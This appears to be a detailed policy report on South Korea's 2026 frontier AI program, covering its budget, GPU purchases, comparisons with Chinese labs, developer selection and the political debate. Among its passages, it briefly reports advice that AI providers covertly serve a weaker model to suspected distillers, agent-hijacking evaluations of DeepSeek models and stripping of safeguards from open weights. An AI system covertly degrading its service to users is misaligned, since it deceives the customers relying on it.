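A developer that follows others can skip experiments that have already failed. DeepSeek has published many of its methods in detail, and its rivals use them. Korean developers can read the same papers. In 2024 DeepSeek described GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that saves memory by removing the extra model older methods used to judge answers. Zhipu adopted GRPO and is now working on a replacement. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash also uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections, a way of linking a model's layers that DeepSeek had published only eight months earlier.

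Some of those methods reduce the amount of arithmetic needed. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. If it used all of them, the same training would take 18 times as much computing and cost about $100 million.

Zhipu has also made large gains without pretraining a new model. GLM-5.3 has the same design and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, but Zhipu gave it one month of additional reinforcement learning on long tasks. The share of tasks it completed in the company's own coding test rose by more than half. Korean models do worst on long agentic tasks, so extra computing would probably help them most if used for this kind of training.

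Another saving comes from distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Suppose each exchange had 5,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens. The total would be

16 million × 5,000 × $15 ÷ 1 million = $1.2 million.

Korea has budgeted nearly $600 per million tokens for its training data, 40 times as much. Nobody outside these companies knows how much Claude's answers improved their models. The 16 million exchanges are a tiny part of what a model trains on, but they could still matter a lot in post-training, where a small number of good examples can greatly improve a model.

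A Korean developer with the state as a shareholder could hardly break Anthropic's terms of service in the same way. But it could learn from Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's R1, whose license explicitly allows distillation. It is unclear whether the frontier program will allow this, because it may keep the older contest's rule that models be built from scratch. Ryu wants a model just behind China's best, and a ban on distillation would rule out the cheapest way to build one.

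### Cheaper to use, dearer to develop

Reports that Chinese AI is getting cheaper usually refer to the price of using a model, which fell in 2026 while the cost of developing one rose.

GLM-5.3-Flash costs customers a tenth as much as GLM-5.2 and, according to Zhipu, performs better. Yan said MiniMax wanted its next model, M3.1, to cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch. Over the same period MiniMax's R&D expenses more than doubled.

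A model's price doesn't even closely track the cost of running it. Zhipu cut its cost per token by 80% in 2026, yet its average price for developers doubled because customers were willing to pay more for stronger models.

The cost of training a model of a given quality has fallen. GLM-5.3-Flash took about as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek V3 and is a far better model. But developers have used the savings to train more capable models. Korea and the labs it is trying to catch will all benefit from the same savings, so an old figure like $5.6 million is a poor guide to the cost of a competitive model in 2028.

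### Why Korea may get less for the same money

Zhipu has been developing models since its founding in 2019 and had 981 employees in June 2026. The frontier program has no team yet. Its talent budget of 25 billion won, about $19 million, would cover the payroll of either Zhipu or MiniMax for roughly seven weeks. Motif needed fewer than 30 people to build Korea's best model of the year, but that model was still well behind the Chinese leaders. Running a cluster of 10,000 GPUs also takes specialists that a company of Motif's size is unlikely to have.

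Experience also makes each new model cheaper. Zhipu released six GLM models in about 11 months, so it could test an idea on one and use it in the next. It has also built thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, each with a program that checks the result. AI now does much of the work of creating these tasks, although Zhipu says people still often have to intervene. A new Korean developer would have to build a similar collection while training its first large model.

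Zhipu also learns from its users. More than 7.4 million developers and companies have signed up to its platform, and it filters records of long tasks from its developer community and trains on them. When it offered GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously on two outside platforms, customers ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days. Zhipu can't train on most of that, but it quickly learns where a model fails. Korea can buy a trillion tokens of books and news, but it can't get this kind of feedback until it has a model that people want to use.

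The Chinese labs also had infrastructure to build on. High-Flyer was running a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s before DeepSeek existed, and Alibaba's Qwen team works inside one of China's largest cloud companies. In June 2026 Zhipu agreed to pay 292 million yuan ($43 million) for 60% of a company that specializes in AI infrastructure. In Korea, Naver and SK Telecom are experienced operators and would start with some of the same advantages if either wins. A startup would have to rent infrastructure or learn to run its own.

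None of this rules out success, and a budget six times what Zhipu spent on its best year leaves room for a lot of waste. Time is scarcer than money. Zhipu took 11 months to climb from 32 to 60 with an experienced team and working computers, and Korea's developer will start with neither.

### The chips Korea can buy

Korea does have one clear advantage over Chinese labs because, as an American ally, it can order Nvidia's Rubin GPUs like any other customer. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022, and it banned sales of the H800 a year later. When President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, he excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations.

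At 8-bit precision, a Rubin GPU is 8.8 times as fast as an H200. A Chinese lab would need 88,000 H200s to match the peak speed of Korea's 10,000 Rubin GPUs, and spreading a training run over that many chips is much harder than over 10,000.

The advantage in cost is smaller, because Korea is paying so much for each GPU:

$285,000 ÷ 8.8 = $32,000 for the equivalent of one H200.

H200s have typically sold for $30,000 to $40,000, excluding servers and networking. Korea's price includes both, so it still gets a better deal, but far less than 8.8 times better.

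Chinese labs have adapted to the restrictions. Some have trained models on Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. DeepSeek made up for the H800's slow links by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips. Zhipu uses more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips to serve customers, which should free more of its imported ones for training. It says the Chinese chips have too little memory but are now about as economical as mainstream imported GPUs for coding work. MiniMax is adapting its models to Chinese chips and expects to bring a large cluster of them online soon. DeepSeek is reportedly designing its own chip.

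Export controls reduce what the Chinese labs can get for their money, which helps Korea. But the controls have also forced those labs to become unusually efficient, so a Korean developer could have better chips and still get less out of them. Korea's advantage could also disappear quickly if Washington loosened the rules or Chinese chips became good enough for large training runs, because DeepSeek has $23 billion to buy chips.

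### The ratios

The last table compares Korea's funding with what the Chinese labs spend or have raised. Its last column again assumes that private investors match the public money in full.

| Chinese spending or funding | Amount | $3.46 billion covers | With private match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, final run | $5.6 million (2024) | 620 runs | 1,240 runs |
| MiniMax, R&D compute | $456 million a year (early 2026) | 7.6 years | 15 years |
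| Zhipu, R&D compute | $490 million a year (early 2026) | 7.1 years | 14 years |
| DeepSeek and High-Flyer, all computing | $640 million a year (early 2025) | 5.4 years | 11 years |
| Zhipu, all R&D from 2022 to June 2026 | $1.2 billion | 2.9 times over | 5.7 times over |
| MiniMax, money raised in July 2026 | $2 billion | 1.7 times over | 3.5 times over |
| Zhipu, money raised in July 2026 | $4 billion | 86% | 1.7 times over |
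| DeepSeek, money raised in 2026 | $23 billion | 15% | 30% |
| Alibaba, cloud and AI infrastructure | $18 billion a year (2025 plan) | 70 days | 141 days |
| ByteDance, all capital spending | $23 billion a year (2026 plan) | 55 days | 110 days |

The rows measured in years make Korea's position look better than it is, because its money is a one-off and Chinese spending is rising. If Zhipu spent its $4 billion over two years, almost all of it on computing, it would spend about $2 billion a year, nearly three times the $710 million a year that Korea's chips represent. If private funding fully matched the public money and was spent in the same proportions, Korea would reach about $1.4 billion a year, which is within range of Zhipu's spending.

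Ryu's goal would have been affordable in 2025 or early 2026, when running a good Chinese lab cost about half a billion dollars a year. The budget is much tighter for 2028, and the goal depends heavily on the private money and a second round of public funding.

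## What must go right after the money is approved

The budget vote settled how much the state can put in, but not who will build the model, on what terms, or whether private investors will add the money that Ryu's goal depends on. The ministry's schedule, as 이 reported it in October, leaves little time to settle these questions. The last two dates in the table are estimates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
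| December 2026 | Ministry invites applications for the frontier program |
| End of January 2027 | Third round of the national foundation model project ends |
| Mid-February 2027 | Ministry names that project's two finalists |
| February 2027 at the earliest | Ministry chooses the frontier developer |
| March 2027 | Work starts |
| Around January 2028 | The new chips start running |
| Around May 2028 | The first full training run ends |

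### Choosing the developer

The call was due right after the vote. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) covered the budget and the industry's reaction the day after the vote but did not mention a call.

The terms were slow to appear. Nam reported that the ministry would outline the application criteria in October. In mid-October, the reporter 유 (2026) complained in an opinion column, *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, that companies still couldn't tell what they would gain by taking part. As of 23 October, Bae had not settled the legal form. If the call opens in early December and closes in time for a February decision, applicants will have about ten weeks to find partners, agree on who is in charge and raise trillions of won.

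The simplest choice is to invest in one existing company, which already has engineers, managers and a chief executive. But the state would also be buying a share of the company's other businesses. A stake in SK Telecom, for instance, would mostly be a stake in a phone network.

A special purpose company avoids that because its shares would represent only the frontier model. But it would start with no staff, and would probably have to borrow people from parent companies that sell competing models and would want their best employees back.

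Ryu also spoke of an "anchor" company with others allied to it, according to 이. The teams in the older contest seem to favor a similar arrangement, since they told the ministry that competing at the frontier would take pooled resources. But each company may still want its own share of the chips. If three partners divided the cluster and trained separately, each would get about 3,300 GPUs, and the program would repeat the older contest on newer hardware. An award that lists a separate GPU allotment for each partner would be an early sign of this.

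Ryu thinks the government owes the two finalists of the older contest some consideration, because they joined on the understanding that winning would bring further support. He also said this must not distort how the money is spent, and that any bonus for them must be fair to outside companies with better technology. Those aims are hard to combine, because a large bonus could let a weaker applicant win the program and a small one would make winning the older contest worth little.

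The schedule makes it worse, because the frontier call is due to open before the older contest ends, so the three remaining teams may have to apply without knowing whether they are finalists. An industry expert who had helped judge the older contest told 이 that this was bound to confuse them. The ministry intends to use the third-round results in the frontier decision. It could still choose a company that lost the older contest, such as Motif or Naver, which might be the right decision but would need explaining by officials.

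The ministry seems to have learned something from the argument over Motif. Ryu said that once it settles the third-round criteria, it will ask each team to confirm in writing that it understands them. For the frontier program, publishing the criteria before the evaluation and the full scores right after it would help even more.

### What the state gets for its money

Bae replaced grants with equity because handing 10,000 GPUs to chosen companies would look like favoritism. Giving the public shares in return addresses part of that complaint, but one developer or group will still receive almost everything, which only a fair competition can justify.

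The legal route for the money is now in place. The Assembly passed the law creating the Future Response Fund on the same night as the budget, by 158 votes to 95 with nine abstentions, 이데일리 reported. The fund's account for economic growth can make grants, loans and equity investments.

The investment must also pass a financial review by the Korea Development Bank, a state-owned policy lender. Ryu warned that this would take a long time, according to 안. Ryu still hoped to choose the developer in February, so the review must either finish within a few weeks or run past the planned March start.

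A bank normally considers how much it could recover if the business failed, and here it could not recover much. If the chips last four years, they will be worth about 1.9 trillion won after two. The purchased data may have little resale value, and a model that falls behind the free Chinese ones has even less. A cautious reviewer would therefore lean toward applicants with other income, such as a phone company or a conglomerate, despite Ryu's promise of a fair chance for startups.

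The state's financiers are comfortable with deals like a recent one for GPUs. On 26 November the National Growth Fund, a separate state investment program, approved money for HMG AI Factory, a special purpose company that Hyundai Motor Group set up to buy about 20,000 of them. *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (도, 2026) gives the breakdown.

| Source of money | Equity | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai companies | 224.8 billion won | – |
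| State fund | 216 billion won | 1 trillion won |
| Private lenders | – | 763.3 billion won |
| Total | 440.8 billion won | 1.7633 trillion won |

The state holds 49% of the shares, so Hyundai keeps control. The company's loans are four times its equity. Lenders could accept that because the company will rent its GPUs to Hyundai, Kia and other group companies, which own it and need the chips for self-driving cars and robots.

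The frontier developer won't have customers like that. Nobody has promised to rent the cluster or buy the model, so it probably can't borrow in the same proportion. If it could, 4.7 trillion won of equity would support almost 19 trillion won of loans, and Korea's money problem would be much smaller. Lenders would want a surer income, so the state has to take the risk as a shareholder.

If the bank is still reviewing the money in the spring, the schedule has already slipped. A review of only a few days would worry me if I were a taxpayer, but it would get the chips ordered.

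### The private money

Participating companies must match the government's investment, and Ryu's word "corresponding" most naturally means won for won. But on 23 October Park Jeong-ha, the opposition lawmaker, described to the Assembly's science committee a company with 16 trillion won of capital, 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. Neither 서's account of the hearing nor a second one by 이 records Bae confirming or correcting the 11 trillion figure.

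The table uses the unrounded 4.675 trillion won for the state's contribution. The ownership column assumes everyone pays the same price per share. The GPU column assumes private money goes to chips in the same proportion as public money, so its figures are upper limits, because private money also has to cover staff pay.

| Private money | Total | US dollars | State's share | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
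| None | 4.675 trillion won | $3.5 billion | 100% | 10,000 |
| Equal match | 9.35 trillion won | $6.9 billion | 50% | 20,000 |
| 11 trillion won | 15.675 trillion won | $11.6 billion | 30% | 33,500 |

The chips in the last row would cost about $2.4 billion a year over four years. That is slightly more than the $2 billion a year Zhipu could spend if it used up its new $4 billion in two years. This version of the program therefore has the best chance of reaching Ryu's goal, although Park raised the figure as a criticism.

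The first row barely works at all, because the public money includes almost nothing for staff.

Raising the money will be hard. An equal match is about 21 times the equity that Hyundai's companies put into HMG AI Factory, a GPU company, and 11 trillion won is 49 times as much. But HMG AI Factory is only the first part of a 9 trillion won plan for AI, robots and energy at Saemangeum, on Korea's west coast. Korean conglomerates can find sums of this size for projects they control and expect to use. Under the frontier program, they would share control of the model with the state, and perhaps with a rival, and their competitors may be free to use it too.

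Foreign investors could fill the gap, but Ryu said the ministry had not yet seriously considered whether to allow them. Officials call the model a national security asset, which makes it awkward to accept foreign shareholders.

Companies are more likely to offer a weak match than none. They could contribute data centers and staff they already have, and value them generously. They could also promise cash for later years, or bring loans from a state-backed fund, which would also be public money. The key figure in the award is the amount of private cash the developer will receive in 2027.

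### Pressure, favoritism and missing records

Park objected to the 16 trillion won company because he thought it could give a particular group a monopoly privilege, and because he suspected the government would pressure companies to supply the private share of the funding. The second worry has a precedent in Korea. Under President Park Geun-hye, conglomerates donated about 77 billion won to two foundations linked to her confidante, and the affair contributed to her removal from office in 2017.

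Bae pointed to the open competition and the switch to equity, which address the first objection better than the second. Even with an open competition, a company that depends on the government for licenses and contracts may find it hard to refuse an invitation to invest. Park will have a stronger case if several conglomerates announce similar sums in the same week without explaining what they will get in return.

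He also wanted to see how the ministry had decided on the program, and complained that it had not handed over even the internal proposal document. He asked why it was withholding the draft budget it had sent to the finance authorities on 29 May.

Bae repeated that some of the meetings had no minutes, and said the ministry had submitted everything it had formally recorded. The finance authorities objected to releasing the draft budget because no ministry had given the Assembly such a document before, but Park's office could come and read it. Bae denied that the president had ordered the program. He said he had explained it at meetings the president attended, but had not heard the president's reaction directly.

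Park's request was reasonable, although letting a lawmaker read the draft is a real concession and missing minutes don't prove that anything improper happened. According to Bae, the need for a frontier model came up after the Mythos preview in April, and the ministry prepared the program in time for the May budget request. That left it less than two months to plan a program costing trillions of won. The public still has no document explaining why 10,000 is the right number of GPUs, and that matters more than whose idea the program was.

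### Getting the chips running

It isn't clear who will order the chips. If the developer does, the order has to wait for the selection, the bank's review and the payment for the shares. The ministry could save months by ordering earlier through the cloud companies it used in 2026. But it would then have to choose the building and the network before the developer could say what it needed, and it might spread the GPUs over several sites again.

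The building is a constraint because most existing server halls would need rebuilding before they could cool the cluster. It fills only 139 racks, but each can give off more than 200 kilowatts of heat, many times what an ordinary server rack does, and needs liquid cooling. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should secure electricity and water for data centers alongside the chips. Hyundai's 20,000 GPUs will also need electricity and water at about the same time.

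Switching the machines on doesn't finish the job either. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. With the same failure rate per GPU, a run on 10,000 would stop about every five hours:

54 × 24 ÷ 419 × 16,384 ÷ 10,000 = 5.1 hours.

When a training run is interrupted, an experienced team restarts it within minutes from a recently saved state. A new team may lose hours each time, which could make a 120-day run much longer.

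The key date is when a single training job first runs on all 10,000 GPUs. If that happens much after January 2028, the Korean model will face stronger rivals. Officials will probably announce how many GPUs they have "secured", as they have with earlier purchases, but "secured" can mean only that they have signed an order.

### Hiring people who can use them

The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax give an idea of what a capable team costs. The figures below show yearly pay per employee, calculated by doubling each company's staff pay for the first half of 2026 and dividing by its number of employees.

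| | Employees | Average yearly pay | In won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 981 | $147,000 | 198 million |
| MiniMax | 568 | $243,000 | 328 million |

If the Korean developer hired 300 people at MiniMax's average pay, its payroll would be about 98 billion won a year, four times the program's whole talent budget. Over four years that would come to 394 billion won, a little over 8% of the private money if it equals the public funding. So the developer can afford these salaries if the private money arrives, and paying the best researchers above that average would be a sensible use of it.

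Shares may matter as much as salaries in recruiting researchers. Anthropic and the listed Chinese labs can offer shares that have, or will soon have, a market price. A new Korean company could offer options, but state ownership may make this harder. Under Korean law, the government can designate a company as a public institution if the state owns at least half of it, or at least 30% with effective control, and government guidelines then restrict what the company can pay. In January 2024 the government removed its own science institutes from the list of public institutions so that they could hire more freely. If private investors match the state's money equally, the state would own half of the frontier developer, which is enough for designation. The investment terms should therefore settle the company's status before it starts recruiting.

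Most of Korea's experienced model builders already have jobs, many of them on teams that may apply. If the two finalists of the older contest continue developing their own models in 2027, they will want to keep the people the frontier program needs. Lawmaker Han Jun-ho warned in October against spending GPUs and money twice on the two programs. Splitting engineers between the programs could do more harm, because the government can't buy more experienced engineers the way it can buy GPUs.

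Ko suggested bringing back retired AI experts to mentor universities and smaller companies, since training new specialists takes time. Such mentors could help a factory adopt AI, but they won't do much for a frontier lab, because the methods are so new that few people who know them have retired. Kim Kee-eung, who heads the National AI Research Hub, asked the government not to neglect young researchers and students while it tries to catch up. His advice fits the program better, although a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish too late for the first model.

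A good early test is whether the applicants can name the people who will lead pretraining, reinforcement learning and cluster operations, and whether those people have agreed to work on the project full time. If they start leaving in the first year, outsiders may notice before they see any benchmark scores.

### Finding customers and paying for the next model

The developer will eventually need income, if only to replace its chips. They lose about $710 million of value a year. Suppose it sells access at an average of 50 cents per million tokens, a price chosen for illustration. To earn that much, it would have to sell

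$710 million ÷ $0.50 × 1 million = 1.4 × 10¹⁵ tokens a year,

or 3.9 trillion a day. Such demand exists for a good model. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash handled about 10 trillion a day during its anonymous trial, though the users may have paid little or nothing.

The developer's own chips would then become the limit. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters at 5% utilisation, all 10,000 GPUs could generate about 3.8 trillion tokens a day. The whole cluster would have to serve customers around the clock to pay for its own replacement, leaving no capacity for training. The finances should be somewhat better than this, because processing input takes less compute than generating output, and a higher price would help a lot. Even so, one cluster can't easily pay for itself while also training the next model.

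Several people who spoke to 김 after the vote wanted the government to become the first customer. Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI company 42Maru, asked it to create early demand and to judge the budget by how many companies grow and how much economic value they produce. Ko argued that public agencies should buy Korean AI services, because building their own chatbots could take business from private companies. A sale to the government would also give a young company a record to show other customers.

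His argument applies to the 250 billion won the ministry plans to spend on a free public chatbot. If that sum went to the frontier developer every year, it would cover about a quarter of the chips' annual depreciation. The developer would also learn from real users, as Chinese labs already do on a large scale.

However, public orders can hide a weak model, because agencies that are required to buy a Korean model will do so even if it isn't good. Private companies can download a Chinese open model for free and run it on their own machines, so their decision to pay for a Korean one would be much better evidence of its quality. If nearly all the revenue in 2028 comes from public bodies, the developer will be relying on state support and will still need to find a private market for the model.

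Publishing the model's weights would make it harder to sell access, because any cloud company could offer the model without having paid to train it. The older contest requires its teams to publish their weights, and an open model would be useful to Korean companies and universities. But the ministry wants the public to share in the returns, which are likely to be smaller the more open the model is. Before investors put in their 4.7 trillion won, they will want to know whether openness or returns take priority.

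Ko also asked the government to reserve some of its GPUs for smaller companies and university labs. That could conflict with the frontier program, which plans to borrow 8,000 GPUs from the pool those users rent from until its own arrive.

For now, the state could easily afford a second round. *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* (임, 2026) reports that the Future Response Fund will start with 201.5 trillion won. The frontier program takes only 2.3% of that. But the headline also warns of rising national debt if the surplus tax revenue stops in 2029, and the first chips would need replacing about three years later, around 2032.

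Other uses will compete for the money. *미래대응기금법 국회 본회의 통과...자체 변경 범위 축소·국채 상환 근거 마련* (송, 2026) reported that the final version of the law lets the government use the fund's spare cash to repay government bonds. The fund also depends on the semiconductor boom, which owes a lot to spending on AI. If that spending fell sharply, GPUs would get cheaper, but Korea's tax surplus would shrink just as private investors lost interest in AI developers.

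The budget calendar may cause problems sooner. The ministry sent its 2027 request to the finance authorities at the end of May 2026. If it follows the same timetable, it must request 2028 money in May 2027, two or three months after work starts and well before the new chips are running. The 2029 request would be due in May 2028, just as the first full training run ends. The government will have to decide on 2028 funding before it has a model to evaluate, or let the developer go a year without new public money while its competitors keep spending.

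## The dispute over whether the plan is realistic

Korean officials, academics and politicians argued about the frontier program through the summer and autumn of 2026, often over different questions. Some disputed facts, such as whether one large cluster would produce a better model than several small ones. Others disagreed over how good a model has to be to be worth having, or over what taxpayers' money is for, and benchmarks cannot settle those questions.

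Several of them also have something to gain or lose.

| Speaker | Role | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bae Kyung-hoon | Science minister | Proposed the program; used to run LG AI Research, which may apply |
| Ryu Je-myung | Second vice science minister | Helps to run the program |
| Kim Kyoung-jin | Former lawmaker, newspaper columnist | No obvious stake |
| Lee Seung-hyun | Adjunct professor, Gachon University | No obvious stake |
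| Choi Kyoung-jin | Head of an AI policy center, Gachon University | No obvious stake |
| Lee Seong-yeob | Professor, Korea University | Former information ministry official and corporate lawyer |
| An Kwang-seob | Adjunct professor, Sejong University | Runs a company, InLevel9 |
| Han Jun-ho | Lawmaker, Democratic Party | Belongs to the president's party |
| Han Dong-hoon | Independent lawmaker | Political rival of the president |
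| Park Jeong-ha, Choi Hyung-du | Lawmakers, People Power Party | Opposition; gain if the program looks bad |

### Would pooling the chips close the gap?

Ryu bases the case for a single large program on a ministry consultation with companies and experts. The ministry asked them whether Korea could catch up by keeping the knockout contest and giving each team more GPUs. According to 안's transcript, Ryu said they broadly agreed that it could not, and that Korea had to concentrate its resources.

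Ryu did not name them, and some may hope to win the larger prize. The ministry also seems to have held this view before the autumn. On 2 July it called talk of 5 trillion won and 10,000 GPUs far too early but already argued for "selection and concentration", according to 이데일리's *과기부 “5조원·GPU 1만개는 너무 앞선 얘기…프론티어 AI 위해 선택과 집중 필요”* (2026).

Kim Kyoung-jin set out a fuller version of the argument in *[김경진의 AI전략노트]〈38〉AI 주권, 흩어진 GPU로는 지킬 수 없다* (2026). Korea's GPUs are scattered among phone companies, internet platforms and research institutes, and he thinks none of them can train a frontier model with the few thousand it has. He wants the state and the companies to pool their money, chips, data and staff in a special purpose company that builds one national model. The partners could use its computing for their own services in proportion to their investment, and defense would get a separate share.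 Both provisions would leave fewer GPUs for training the national model, since a GPU serving a partner's customers can't train it at the same time.

China's experience supports a weaker conclusion than Kim's. Its leading labs compete, run separate clusters and borrow each other's published methods. Each lab also had enough computing, which the Korean teams lacked. Half of Korea's planned cluster would equal about 44,000 H100s, while Zhipu could have rented about 28,000 on its early 2026 budget. On those figures, Korea could fund two developers and keep some competition. Splitting the cluster would be harder to defend by 2028, because Zhipu could rent about 114,000 if it spent its new $4 billion over two years.

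Motif's record complicates both sides' arguments. It built the best Korean model of the year for very little money, but it got into the contest only because a place had become vacant. A program that chose one developer at the start would probably have passed over such a small startup. However, Motif's model was still weaker than a low-priced Chinese one, so competition alone didn't close the gap.

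### Is 4.7 trillion won enough?

The most optimistic figure comes from Bae. According to Kim, he said Korea could attempt a model in the class of Claude Mythos if it had 10,000 B200-class GPUs in one place. The program would buy the equivalent of about 35,000, more than enough by that standard. Kim also said the state had already secured 35,000 GPUs and planned to have 50,000 by 2028, so it would hardly need to buy more. Its main task would be to bring enough of them together.

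Bae's figure is defensible for a single training run. Ten thousand B200s have about 1/3.5 of the speed of the planned cluster, so a 120-day run would give

5.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.5 = 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less computing than that, though Mythos may have been an exception. But the figure leaves out experiments, which take most of a lab's research computing, and assumes a Korean team would use the chips as effectively as Anthropic does. A Korean equivalent of Mythos in spring 2028 would also come two years after Anthropic previewed the original.

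*한준호 의원 "독파모·프론티어 AI, GPU·예산 중복 투입 막아야"* (한, 2026) reported that the government thought 4.6 trillion won alone might not be enough to reach the goal and was considering private investment for that reason. Ryu's target also depends on private money. The program's own sponsors therefore don't claim that US$3.5 billion is enough by itself.

Kim thinks the problem is scale, and compares Korea's spending with the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned to invest in 2026. The comparison overstates the gap, because most of that investment is not for training models, but it supports his narrower point that no Korean company could pay for such a buildup alone.

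### Can Korea afford to stay out?

Bae thinks not trying could be worse than trying and failing. In a Facebook post on 29 September, which Nam quoted, he warned that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become far wider.

The evidence so far only partly supports that forecast. Open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months on average, and any country can download them. As long as Chinese labs keep publishing their best models, a country without a frontier model of its own is several months behind, plus the time it needs to put the published models to use. The gap Bae forecasts would open if those labs stopped publishing them, or if the most valuable abilities never reached the published models.

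Korean organizations have already lost access to closed models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Korea Internet & Security Agency and several Korean chip and telecom companies, which had joined an Anthropic cybersecurity program called Project Glasswing, lost the models overnight. Access returned after 18 days according to Kim, or 19 according to Lee Seung-hyun.

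Lee Seung-hyun used this episode in a September column, *독파모와 프런티어 AI를 계속 가져가야 하는 다섯 가지 이유*, to answer people who ask why Korea doesn't use American or Chinese models. He argued that if government networks had depended on the withdrawn models, they would have stopped for almost three weeks. He also pointed out that US security agencies had advised AI companies to secretly give a weaker model to accounts they suspected of distillation. A foreign customer might therefore get a worse model without knowing it.

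But he recommends a Korean model as a backup, so that government offices, banks and the armed forces can keep working, at reduced capacity if necessary, when a foreign model becomes unavailable. He accepts that much everyday work doesn't need the best model available. His argument for a dependable Korean model is good, but it gives much less reason to build one near the frontier.

A downloaded Chinese model would also keep working if the US cut off access to its models. Lee Seung-hyun distrusts that option because it is hard to verify what a model's weights contain. He cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions in attacks meant to hijack an AI agent. That is a serious weakness, although more training and testing might reduce it for far less than a new model would cost. He also objects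 that users can strip the safeguards from open weights, but this would apply equally to an open Korean model.

Cybersecurity is a better reason for Bae to aim high. He told lawmakers on 6 October that the older project's models were unlikely to reach the level Korea needed after Mythos, ZDNet Korea reported. AI can now find software flaws that people miss, and a defender whose model is much weaker than an attacker's will miss some of the flaws the attacker finds. Korean agencies may also prefer not to send their most sensitive code to a foreign company.

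The first model from the program is unlikely to arrive before spring 2028, and Ryu's goal would put it slightly behind China's best. It could usefully find the flaws that today's strongest models find, but Korea could not rely on it against an attacker using the strongest models of 2028. Korea would therefore still need foreign models and ordinary security work.

Bae has also mentioned drug discovery, new materials, chip design and fusion research. Who built the model matters less for these uses. A Korean chemist can use an American model unless the US government withdraws it again, and an interruption of a few weeks would do less harm in a laboratory than in a power grid.

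According to 서, Bae told lawmakers on 23 October that the program's failure could have major effects on the economy and industry. Korea could bear the financial loss, since the program takes less than 0.6% of one year's budget. Bae may have meant the consequences of having no frontier model, but those would be the same if Korea had never tried to build one.

### A goal that keeps moving

Choi Kyoung-jin wanted the government to explain what it was trying to build and how long that would take, but he didn't argue that Korea should stay out of the competition. He told Lee Gyu-lee that the older project had also aimed to build a frontier model by the standards of its time, and that the frontier would be different again next year.

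The officials' statements support Choi. Bae told the Assembly that this year's standard was clearly different from last year's. Ryu spoke of coming close to China's top open models, but Electronic Times reported on 5 October that the goal was to surpass Moonshot's and Alibaba's open models. A model could easily meet one goal and miss the other.

The ministry can set a clear goal even though the frontier is moving, but the goal needs a named test, a date and a permitted lag. For example, the ministry could promise that in June 2028 the Korean model will match the best open-weight model of December 2027 on Epoch AI's index. Under the earlier projection, that would require a score of about 181, seven points above Fable 5.2. If Chinese labs sped up, the required score would rise, and outsiders could see by how much.

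A month after the cabinet had approved the budget bill, Ryu was still asking experts what result would justify the money.

Choi and Ryu could agree on every score the model will get and still disagree about whether matching a six-month-old Chinese model is worth 4.7 trillion won, because the value of such a model depends on who uses it. A shop that wants a cheap assistant has little reason to wait for the Korean model when it can download the Chinese one, but a defense agency that refuses to run Chinese software might accept a model that is six months behind.

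### One program or two

Lee Seong-yeob thinks the government should run one program. In August he wrote in *[이성엽의 IT프리즘] 국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분* (2026) that a separate frontier program could duplicate the older project's goals and support, and he suggested turning the older project into the frontier program. He also questioned whether another knockout round was the best way to choose a developer. He acknowledged that dividing resources encourages competition, but doubted it would give Korea enough scale to compete with American and Chinese models.

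By October the government had decided to keep both, and his criticism sharpened. He told Lee Gyu-lee that once a frontier-level Korean model existed, companies and public institutions would probably use it instead of the older project's models. He wondered whether that project still had a purpose beyond complying with existing policy.

Bae had already defended the older project in a Facebook post on 29 September. He argued that industry doesn't need a huge frontier model for every job, and that companies also care about cost, speed, security and how well a model suits their field. He wants the older project to spread AI through industry and government while the frontier program works on harder scientific and security problems. The frontier program would draw on the older project's engineers and methods and share its discoveries in return.

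Prices don't yet show a Korean advantage in cheap models. An Kwang-seob compared Upstage's Solar Pro 4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] AI지원 韓中日 다른 접근..."더 줄까"에서 벗어나야* (2026), using figures from OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models.

| 22 August 2026 | Solar Pro 4 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| List price per million input tokens | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| List price per million output tokens | $1.20 | $1.20 |
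| Longest text it can handle | 524,288 tokens | 1.05 million tokens |
| Output speed per second | 39 tokens | up to 81 tokens |

Upstage was offering a 90% discount at the time, so customers actually paid much less for Solar Pro 4. An took its use by the Korean web portal Daum, 16.7 billion tokens in all, as evidence that the strategy was working. But even at the full output price, that many tokens would cost only

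16,700 million × $1.20 ÷ 1 million = $20,040.

OpenRouter handles only part of Upstage's business, so the company's total sales are larger. Still, this is weak evidence that the market is big enough to support a separate national project.

Lee Seong-yeob is probably right about where the two programs should end up. A developer with a strong large model can use that model's answers to train small, cheap ones, so the frontier developer could eventually supply both kinds. Bae has the better argument for the next year or so, because the frontier program won't have a large model to work from before 2028.

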